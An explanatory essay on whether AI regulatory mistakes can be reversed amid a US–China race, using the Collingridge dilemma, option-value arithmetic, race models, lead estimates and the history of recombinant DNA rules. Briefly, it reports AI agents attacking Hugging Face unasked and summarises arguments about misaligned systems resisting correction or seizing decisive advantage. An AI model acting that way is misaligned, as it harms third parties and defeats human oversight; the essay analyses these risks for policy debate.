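# Whether mistakes in regulating AI can be undone during a technology race

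## What makes a regulatory mistake reversible

Governments are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) while they and their companies compete to develop it. Some of those rules will turn out badly, and so will some decisions not to make rules. In most areas of law this is tolerable because legislatures can amend bad statutes and agencies can withdraw bad regulations. People disagree about whether the same is true for AI. Some argue that a country that loses its lead in a technology race will never regain it, so one bad restriction does permanent damage. Others fear that nobody can recall a dangerous system once it is in use.

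Both worries are about reversibility, meaning how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the effects of a decision. Economists and scholars of technology policy studied this problem decades ago, mostly in relation to forests, motorways and power stations, and they developed most of the concepts needed for AI.

Regulators can make two kinds of mistake. A mistake of restriction is a rule that forbids or slows something that would have done more good than harm, such as a ban on a diagnostic program that would have caught tumours early. A mistake of permission is allowing something that does more harm than good, whether by decision or by inaction, as when a parliament never votes on a dangerous product. Because both definitions depend on results, even a careful official can make a mistake, and people who disagree about the results will disagree about whether there was one.

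Overly strict rules are often harder to recognize as mistakes than overly lax ones. People harmed by a product on the market complain and sue, but patients whom a banned program would have helped do not know that it would have helped them. The best evidence that the ban was wrong may come from a country that never imposed it.

Repeal means withdrawing, delaying or replacing a rule. Recovery means returning, after repeal, to roughly where things would have been without the mistake. Suppose a town council bans parking on the main street, and over three years the bakery and the hardware shop lose their customers and close. The council can fully repeal the ban in a single evening's vote, and drivers can then park again. But the street has not recovered, because the baker has retired and her customers have got used to the retail park on the ring road. Recovery is also harder to judge than it looks,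 because it depends on what would have happened without the ban. If online shopping would have closed the hardware shop anyway, the ban did less damage than a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of why correction comes late. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that later writers cite it far more than they engage with it.

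Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, decades later, a great deal else depended on the car. Collingridge called this growing interdependence entrenchment. To change one technology, people must also change many others. Expectations can entrench a technology too. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's "hedging circle", in which energy planners add power stations in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as a result. The forecast then looks correct, so the planners have no reason to suspect an error.

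Collingridge thought that people who decide about a new technology cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. He had little hope of better prediction, so he focused on making later correction cheap. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his test for an easily corrected, or "corrigible", decision. If the decision is wrong, people can discover the error quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can remove that damage quickly and cheaply. He called the price of the remedy the control cost. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, and wanted to keep several competing technologies available. His examples of bad choices included nuclear power, large irrigation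 schemes and the American space shuttle, all slow to build, expensive, and dependent on specialised infrastructure.

Collingridge was writing about technologies, but his test works for rules as well, and some legislatures now write rules with revision in mind.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that people are least able to say how much of it to pay for in the early period, when Collingridge most wants them to pay for it. Someone who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy also points out that mistakes may be rare or trivial, and that a less flexible course can be more reasonable when time is short, as in the race to the moon, the search for an AIDS cure or the rush to be first in a market. These objections count heavily against corrigibility as a universal rule, but much less against the modest version Croy himself ends up with,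 which is to make sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge listed competition between firms, nations or regional blocs among the obstacles to correcting mistakes. Competitors take one future for granted and try to get there faster, so fewer alternatives survive and influential people become less critical. So Croy's racer may have good reason to give up flexibility but still be badly placed to notice that the race was a mistake.

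In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, Shen, a law professor in Shanghai, applies the point to AI law and argues that rival states add a second dilemma to the technological one. Shen says they adopt export controls (rules that require a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad), investment screening and subsidies in the name of national security, which distorts what each could learn from the others' rules. If that is right, competition undermines the evidence from abroad that would otherwise show a country its rules were too strict. But this is a broad claim about incentives, and a country that sees a rival prosper under looser rules may also learn faster than it would have alone.

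### Option value

Economists arrived at a related idea through cost-benefit analysis. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an authority that must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, which cannot be undone. If the authority expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, preservation has a value beyond recreation because it keeps the choice open. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace a range of possible outcomes with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they do not mind risk.

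The usual name for this extra worth is option value, or quasi-option value where economists need to separate it from an older concept tied to risk aversion. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a compact formula. Let A and B be the later benefits of acting and of holding back, both uncertain today, and let E stand for the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Then:

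option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term is the figure for someone who learns before choosing, and the second is the figure for someone who must choose using today's averages. The first is never lower than the second, and the two are equal if nothing is learned. Fisher states explicitly that postponement has value only because the decision-maker expects to know more later.

It is less clear how much the option is worth in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, finds few estimates. In one of them, a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. A 2008 survey about water quality in an Iowa lake suggests that option value can be large. Corrigan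 and colleagues estimated that committing now, without another year's learning, would cost more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average for the improvement, though they had only 158 respondents.

### A worked example with a rival

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a government must decide whether to allow a new AI system. Deploying it brings a gain of 10 now. In the next period, it is equally likely to bring another gain of 10 or a loss of 30, and everyone learns which at the start of that period.

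| Choice | Total if the news is good | Total if the news is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Deploy now, withdraw after bad news | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Wait, but a rival deploys meanwhile | 0 | −30 | −15 |

Deploying irreversibly now is worth 10 + ½(10) + ½(−30) = 0. A government that waits gives up the first 10 but deploys only after good news, so waiting is worth ½(10) + ½(0) = 5. Deploying now and never deploying are both worth 0, so all 5 is option value.

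If the government could withdraw the system after bad news at no cost, deploying at once would be worth 15 and there would be no reason to wait. Withdrawal usually has some cost c, which reduces the value of deploying to 15 − c/2. That is still more than the 5 from waiting as long as c is below 20. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree that depends on c, which is Collingridge's control cost. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and it separates effects that fade by themselves from those that somebody has to work to undo.

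Now add a rival. With probability q it deploys while the government waits, takes the gain for itself and exposes the government's own population to the harm. The government then gets nothing if the news is good and loses 30 if it is bad, an average of −15. Waiting is worth

(1 − q) × 5 + q × (−15) = 5 − 20q

At q = 0.25, waiting is worth 0, the same as irreversible deployment. At higher values of q, waiting is worth less (−5 at q = 0.5, for instance), so the government does better to deploy at once, even though the system is no safer than before and the expected gain from deploying is still 0.

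In this sum, q represents competitive pressure, the expectation that a rival state or firm will gain if one's own side slows down or accepts a disadvantage. This expectation affects the decision even when it is wrong. A government that believes q is 0.3 when it is actually 0.2 will deploy when it should have waited.

The result also holds only if the harm from a rival's system crosses the border. If the government loses only the gain when a rival deploys, waiting is worth 5 − 5q, which never falls below 0, so with these numbers the lost gain alone never justifies deploying early. Deploying first must also prevent the rival's harm. If the rival deploys with probability q whatever the government does, and its system adds another loss of 30 when the news is bad, deploying now is worth −15q and waiting is worth 5 − 20q, so waiting is never worse. Much of the argument about racing therefore depends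 on the factual question of whether moving first prevents the harm or adds to it.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, but this is often untrue of technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the *UCLA Law Review*, restates Collingridge's view that a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it and scale it up. If deployment is the only source of information, a government that waits learns nothing, and the value of waiting falls from 5 to 0. A trial that the government can easily stop is then worth much more than a pause. A rival's deployment might also provide the information, but by then the harm may already have occurred.

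### When the restriction is the irreversible act

Restricting AI can have irreversible effects, as deploying it can, so caution does not always mean restriction. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) explains that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. The more useful economic sense concerns sunk costs, which is spending that nobody can recover. Environmental rules that force firms to replace equipment impose such costs, so the regulator faces "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". The OECD also finds irreversibility on both sides of climate policy, where action commits money permanently and delay lets warming build up.

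A ban can also be hard to undo. Suppose that banning a technology prevents 10 of harm now. Later, with equal odds, the ban proves right and prevents another 10, or proves wrong and does 30 of harm because the engineers and customers have gone abroad and will not come back. On average, the ban is worth 0, while leaving the technology legal for one period and then deciding is worth 5. If repeal reliably brought the industry home, so that a mistaken ban did no further harm, banning at once would be worth 15.

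Option value favours whichever act is easier to undo, so it does not generally support either restriction or permission. In most real disputes, both are hard to undo to some extent. Sunstein argues that the choice depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, which must be judged from evidence.

### Four questions for every case

Evidence of that kind has to come from past decisions, and four questions make those decisions comparable.

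The time taken to reverse a mistaken restriction runs from the day the rule took effect until it was withdrawn, delayed or replaced. If the mistake was to allow something, the time runs from that decision, or from the point at which a rule was possible, until a rule was introduced. Where the record allows, it helps to separate the time people needed to discover the error from the time they needed to act on it.

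Recovery from a regulatory mistake can be full, partial or absent, and measuring it always requires an estimate of where things would have stood without the mistake. Some effects might remain after repeal, such as lost market share, lost skills or an entrenched rival. If the mistake was to permit something that should have been restricted, the lasting effects might include injuries and copies of a program that nobody can retrieve.

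Competition can make a regulatory mistake easier or harder to reverse. A rival's success can show a government that its rule was wrong and give it a reason to repeal the rule quickly. But by then the rival may hold the market that the repeal was meant to win back. Fear of a rival can also stop a government from tightening a rule that everyone agrees is too loose.

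## The argument that a race allows no second attempt

Many people who write about AI policy believe that a race leaves no chance to correct a bad decision, but they disagree about whether the fatal mistake would be to restrict AI too much or too little.

### If a rival takes the lead for good

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. But in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", because if they slow by more, Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

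American officials use the race as a reason to avoid safety rules more generally. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples and criticises them. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's aims match those of its makers. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted from Reuters in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

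For a restriction to be a fatal error, four things must be true:

1. The rule slows the country that adopts it and does not slow the rival.
2. The country loses more time than it had in hand.
3. Once the rival is ahead, it stays ahead or uses its advantage to shut everyone else out.
4. Living with the rival's lead is worse than the harm the rule would have prevented.

If all four hold, a legislature can repeal the rule, but the country will not recover. If one fails, the rule may still be bad, but its effects are either temporary or worth accepting. Amodei limits how much time can be lost, so his position allows rules that cause a delay shorter than the country's lead. Hegseth's position allows much less regulation, because he thinks the risk of being slow is already the larger one.

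An essay from the Hoover Institution uses nineteenth-century China as a warning to the United States. China resisted railways and factories, and within decades it had lost wars and territory to countries that had adopted them. But the essay also describes today's China as a fast-advancing rival in AI, so the damage lasted for generations and then ended. Generations of damage would be a terrible result of a bad rule, but the example doesn't show that a country never gets a second chance.

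### If nobody can take the system back

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue for the opposite fear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system's behaviour looks right, rather than writing its aims line by line, and they cannot tell from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. A system that is more capable than people and has the wrong aims would stop them from correcting it, whereas in most engineering people can learn from a failure, such as a bridge collapse, and build the next one stronger. Experiments on weaker systems are of limited help, because those systems are unable to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of systems more capable than people by international agreement.

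The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out much of this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. A system with the wrong goals might behave well only until it had such an advantage. Bostrom also considered a perfectly controlled system, which could let whoever controls it make their own rule permanent.

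Competition can lead developers to race even when they would rather be careful. A developer that expects its rivals to go ahead may conclude that its own caution changes only who builds the system. That is a good reason to race only if it matters who wins. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it does not matter, because the system kills everyone whoever builds it. A government that believed them would see nothing to gain by coming first. If the danger is a permanent dictatorship, the winner matters a great deal, and racing is easier to defend.

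An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on whether people can still correct such failures. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei points out that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that a swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. People had a second attempt this time, and the dispute is about whether they would have one after a similar failure by a stronger system.

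The two fears are compatible, and Amodei holds a version of both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he still wants to slow down. The blogger Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a difficulty in this. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, given that factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States would still control it. The logic seems right to me, whatever the probabilities. The more powerful we assume AI to be in order to argue that a rival's lead would be permanent, the more we have to worry about losing control of our own system.

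### What a rule costs in months

A rule that slows progress by a fraction s for D months sets developers back s × D months. If it slows American developers by 20% for 18 months, they end up 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 months behind where they would have been. Repeal stops the loss from growing but does not recover the 3.6 months. To recover them, American developers would have to go faster than they did before the rule, or the rival would have to slow down. Amodei's limit is that s × D must stay below L, the American lead in months.

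Most estimates of L are well under a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about 6 to 7 months behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the same figure from the research group Epoch AI for the gap between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Other estimates measure how far the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. This is a different quantity but a related one, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Ahmed reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 3 to 6 months in September.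 Ahmed adds that it may since have grown to as much as 9 months.

| Estimate | Lag in months | What remains after losing 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| China behind the US (ChinaTalk) | 6 to 7 | 2.4 to 3.4 |
| Open-weight models, AI Security Institute (NDTV) | 4 to 7 | 0.4 to 3.4 |
| Open-weight models, Mozilla, September (Ahmed) | 3 to 6 | −0.6 to 2.4 |
| Open-weight models, November (Ahmed) | up to 9 | up to 5.4 |

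By ChinaTalk's estimate, the rule uses up a little more than half of the US lead. A 20% slowdown would use up all of it in 30 to 35 months, and a complete halt would do so in 6 or 7 months. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. That is about two to four times the current lead, so by his own limit the United States could not take that much time unless China slowed down too.

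Estimates based on test scores make the lead look smaller. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and then to 3%. But a percentage on a test does not translate into a number of months. A model can score nearly as well as another, as DeepSeek's did with 81.1 to Anthropic's 83.4 on one benchmark, and still be half a year behind on harder work. The estimates in months suit this calculation better, although they too depend on which tasks the testers choose.

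A slowdown of 20% is also far more than most proposed safety rules would cause, if Scott Alexander is right. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he estimated that the disclosure and testing rules then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and the next round of proposals perhaps another 1%. He put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold, equal to a lead of one to two years. An extra 2% in costs would reduce that advantage to about 9.8-fold. If each tenfold step equals one to two years, the American lead would shrink by three to six days.

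Alexander got his figure of 1% by asking people who work at AI companies. He also considers a case in which the figure is ten times too low and there are ten such rules. Together, the rules would double the cost of training and, by the same conversion, use up 3.6 to 7.2 months, most or all of the present lead. He excludes rules on the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, which he thinks could do real damage that an advantage in computing power would not offset.

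The formula s × D also assumes that the rival keeps its speed, which ChinaTalk disputes. Chinese developers save effort by training models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation, and by adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice its actual lag. When the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy. If a 3.6-month delay in the United States also delayed China by half as much, the American lead would shrink by 1.8 months. The half is only an illustration, but if China is delayed at all, a rule reduces the lead by less than the formula predicts. The follower also has less to copy as it draws level, so a country that relies on copying will find it harder to overtake than to catch up.

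### When a few months become permanent

Whether a loss of 3.6 months matters in the long run depends on how capability grows. Let A be a developer's capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^(1+b)

where k is a constant and b measures how much AI speeds up its own development. If b = 0, growth is exponential, and capability doubles in a fixed time. Say that it doubles every six months. A developer with a six-month lead is then always twice as capable as its follower. If a rule cuts the lead to 2.4 months, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and stays there. The loss is lasting, but it never gets worse.

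If b is greater than 0, each gain in capability also raises the percentage rate of growth. With b = 1, for example, doubling capability doubles that rate. The equation then has the solution

A(t) = [bk(T − t)]^(−1/b)

where T is a date at which capability would become infinite. A follower on the same path, L months behind, has the capability that the leader had L months ago, so the leader's advantage is

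ratio = [(T − t + L)/(T − t)]^(1/b)

This grows without limit as T approaches. For a lead of six months the numbers are:

| Months before T | Ratio if b = 0 (doubling every 6 months) | Ratio if b = 0.5 | Ratio if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 49 | 7 |

In the accelerating cases, the follower stays six months behind throughout but eventually can no longer compete. A rule that delayed the leader by seven months would put the follower one month ahead, and the ratio would then grow in the follower's favour. This is the best mathematical support for the belief that a small restriction can lose the leader the race. If b is below 0, the ratio shrinks towards 1 and the lead matters less every year.

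No real quantity can become infinite, so chips, electricity or the difficulty of the remaining problems must eventually slow the leader down. The follower then goes through the same acceleration a few months later. Arbel and Tokson make this reply and add that a country could make its advantage permanent only by using it to conquer or disable its rival in the meantime. For a lead to last, then, b must be positive and the acceleration must carry the leader far enough, before it fades, to stop the follower from catching up.

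The evidence on b from 2026 is thin. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He can see unpublished results from his own company, and if he is right about the cause, b is above 0. But faster progress alone would not establish this, because more chips and researchers would also speed up progress. In May, before the period he describes, Arbel and Tokson gave reasons to expect the opposite. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and models have improved by roughly equal steps each time developers multiplied the resources.

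Estimates of the lag are not enough to answer the question either. If both countries were on the same accelerating path and neither copied the other, the lag in months would stay constant while the gap in capability widened. Up to October, published estimates showed both the lag and the gap in scores shrinking, which suggests that copying outweighed any acceleration. Ahmed's figure of nine months could be an early sign that acceleration is starting to outweigh copying. But he also points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would widen the gap whatever the value of b.

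Companies have copied AI advances quickly in the past. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. The same openness would help the United States if it fell behind, although Chinese companies might publish less if they were ahead. Some technologies are much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and unwritten skills. AI needs those chips, and Anthropic bases its case for democratic leadership largely on the American lead in computing power.

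Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether more capable AI quickly brings more power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI, like electricity, changes the world only as fast as organisations learn to use it, which takes decades. If so, a rival with a better model would still have to rebuild its industries and armed forces around it, and others could respond in the meantime. The argument also applies to loss of control, because slow adoption gives people time to notice and fix harm. It is less reassuring about a system that does damage before anyone adopts it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while their own developer was evaluating them, not because an industry had adopted them too fast.

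### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race that happens once. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster. The model includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

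Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by g. If the leader chooses safety x, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than x − g, and winning is worth about x − g to it. Losing is worth x(1 − e), where e is enmity. The leader is secure as long as losing is at least as good for the runner-up as winning, so x can be at most g/e. With g = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%.

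In this model a lead helps because the leader can use it to improve safety, as Amodei hopes to do. But reducing hostility has the same effect, so a policy that widens the lead while angering the rival may achieve nothing. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and were surprised to find that better information about who is ahead can increase it too.

By the same formulas, if a one-sided law forces the leader to choose full safety while g = 0.3 and e = 1, the runner-up wins with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%. Someone who cares only about avoiding disaster would call this law a success, but the leader's government would call it a fatal mistake, because at e = 1 it considers defeat as bad as disaster. They disagree only about how bad the rival's victory would be.

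*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many steps. At each step a developer either follows safety procedures, which cost money, or skips them and moves v times as fast. Skipping them risks a setback that wipes out the developer's gains, with probability r for a developer that skips them every time. Others may also detect the unsafe behaviour, and the developer then earns nothing for that step. Some simulated developers always follow the procedures, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, developers imitate whichever strategy earns more.

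In a short race the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. If all developers skip safety, they finish v times as fast but keep their gains only with probability 1 − r. Safety is therefore better for the group when r > 1 − 1/v. Individual developers have more reason to skip safety than the group does, because an unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. Safe behaviour spreads by itself only when r > 1 − 1/(3v).

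If skipping safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, developers skip safety even though all of them would be better off if nobody did, so a safety rule helps. Above 78%, developers are careful without a rule. Below 33%, the group does better by taking the risk, so a safety rule is a mistake of restriction. In a long race (more than about 10,000 steps with the paper's parameter values), earnings along the way matter more and careful strategies usually win. Under some conditions, developers in a long race are too careful, and a government would do better to encourage risk.

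So a regulator who misjudges the length of the race could make either kind of mistake with the same rule. The exact thresholds deserve little weight, since Han and colleagues had no data on real developers and chose the numbers themselves. They report similar results when a setback also hurts other developers. A more basic limit is that their model leaves out the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares fear, one that ends all further attempts. Developers in the model learn by imitation over many rounds, and they lose their earnings after a setback, but the population can continue.

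### A lead that is never large enough

If Amodei is right that the size of a country's lead limits how much it can slow down, a larger lead should allow more regulation. Qian doubts that it would in practice. On a visit to Washington, she met people who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, but none had a clear answer when she asked how big. Amodei wants it "as large as possible". Qian argues that fear of China does not depend on the measured capability of Chinese models, because people who hear that those models are behind turn to some other supposed Chinese advantage, such as talent, electricity or data.

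Qian finds these advantages exaggerated or irrelevant. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers are short of advanced chips to run on it.

Her evidence about attitudes comes largely from conversations, and policymakers might name a threshold if a law required one. But the reaction to the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026 fits her account. NDTV reports that when the model topped a coding leaderboard, the White House adviser David Sacks took this as proof that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. If policymakers treat a narrow lead as a reason to avoid rules and a wide lead as something to widen further, they will never find the size of the lead a reason to adopt a rule. Competitive pressure would then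 keep a mistaken decision to allow something in place long after the evidence showed it was wrong.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries which drop safety rules to get ahead in the race do not stay ahead, and that they are left with less protection against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. As evidence that leads do not last, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri adds that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he points to research finding that environmental regulation has generally had small effects on competitiveness.

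The environmental comparison is the weaker part of his case. A carmaker that meets a pollution standard a year late can still sell cars, but people who fear a permanent Chinese lead believe a year could decide the race. His point about short-lived leads is stronger, but rules would still have a downside. If capabilities spread within months, a country that slows down may lose its lead quickly, even if it can regain it just as quickly later.

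### Rivalry as a source of second attempts

Some historians have argued that competition between states corrects mistakes, and their favourite example is also Chinese. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages with enormous fleets, which reached as far as East Africa, and then it stopped. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) Jared Diamond argued that one decision could end the voyages because China had one government. Europe had many governments, so Columbus could keep asking until someone paid for his ships, even though the king of Portugal refused him and Spain at first did too. Eric Jones had made a broader case for the benefits of a divided Europe in *The European Miracle* (1981). On this view a race gives a society its second attempt, because when one country mistakenly bans something, others are still free to show that the ban was a mistake.

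Historians of China have objected to nearly every part of the comparison. Edward Dreyer, in *Zheng He* (2007), describes the voyages as an expensive effort to bring foreign rulers into China's tribute system, with little interest in exploration. The court also had a dangerous northern frontier to defend, so ending the voyages may have been sensible. Chinese seafaring continued after they ended. A ban on private overseas trade had been in place since 1371, before the voyages began, and the court did not relax it until 1567, but large-scale smuggling kept much of the trade going. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and he explains Europe's later lead mainly by coal and American land. If he is right, China did not fall behind because it stopped the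 fleets.

Even if Diamond is right about Europe, rivalry is much better at correcting the rejection of a good proposal than the acceptance of a bad one. Suppose that five rulers judge a proposal independently and that each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If the proposal is good, all five will refuse it only about 0.03% of the time. If it is bad, at least one will accept it 67% of the time, compared with 20% under a single ruler. Columbus's critics were right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. He survived the error because he reached the Americas first, and the people who lived there could not undo Spain's decision to let him sail.

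## Recombinant DNA and nuclear power in the United States

In the 1970s American officials tightened the rules for two technologies because nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Biologists had learned to move genes between species, and some feared creating a new disease. Utilities were ordering large nuclear reactors, and an accident at one might spread radioactive material over a city. The biologists were free of most of their restrictions by 1982, but the nuclear regulator was still rewriting its rules in November 2026.

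### Gene splicing under guard

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined together from different sources. They cut a gene out of one cell and insert it into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, so biologists wondered what would happen if bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus escaped.

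In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biologist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. This voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months, and Cook-Deegan knew of nobody who broke it (*Do Research Moratoria Work?*). In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the estimated risk.

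The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. A P1 laboratory was like any hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients. P2 added safety cabinets, and P3 added a constant inward flow of air. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

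The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the higher levels, researchers weakened the strain further, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight and dependent on nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a physical and a biological level, and banned a few experiments. They bound only scientists with NIH money, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily.

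### Six months to see the problem, two years to fix it

Fredrickson, the NIH director who had issued the guidelines, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they "clearly needed revision". The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. But the revised guidelines did not take effect until 2 January 1979, thirty months after the originals.

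The delay came mostly from procedure. The NIH had promised frequent revisions without saying how it would make them. Fredrickson had the authority to issue guidelines, but in practice he had to publish drafts, hold hearings, prepare an environmental assessment and satisfy the staff of his superior, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. According to Talbot, the NIH mailed the 1978 draft to more than 2,500 people. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who later served on the NIH's advisory committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of a procedure for revising the rules may have been a bigger problem than their strictness. Without one, any proposed change could look like a breach of the code.

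The 1979 version fixed this. Anyone could propose a change, which the NIH then published at least 30 days before a meeting of its advisory committee. The committee discussed the proposal in public and voted, and the NIH director decided. The NIH then made changes roughly every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists the main ones. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment required for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research. By then some scientists wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a simpler version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

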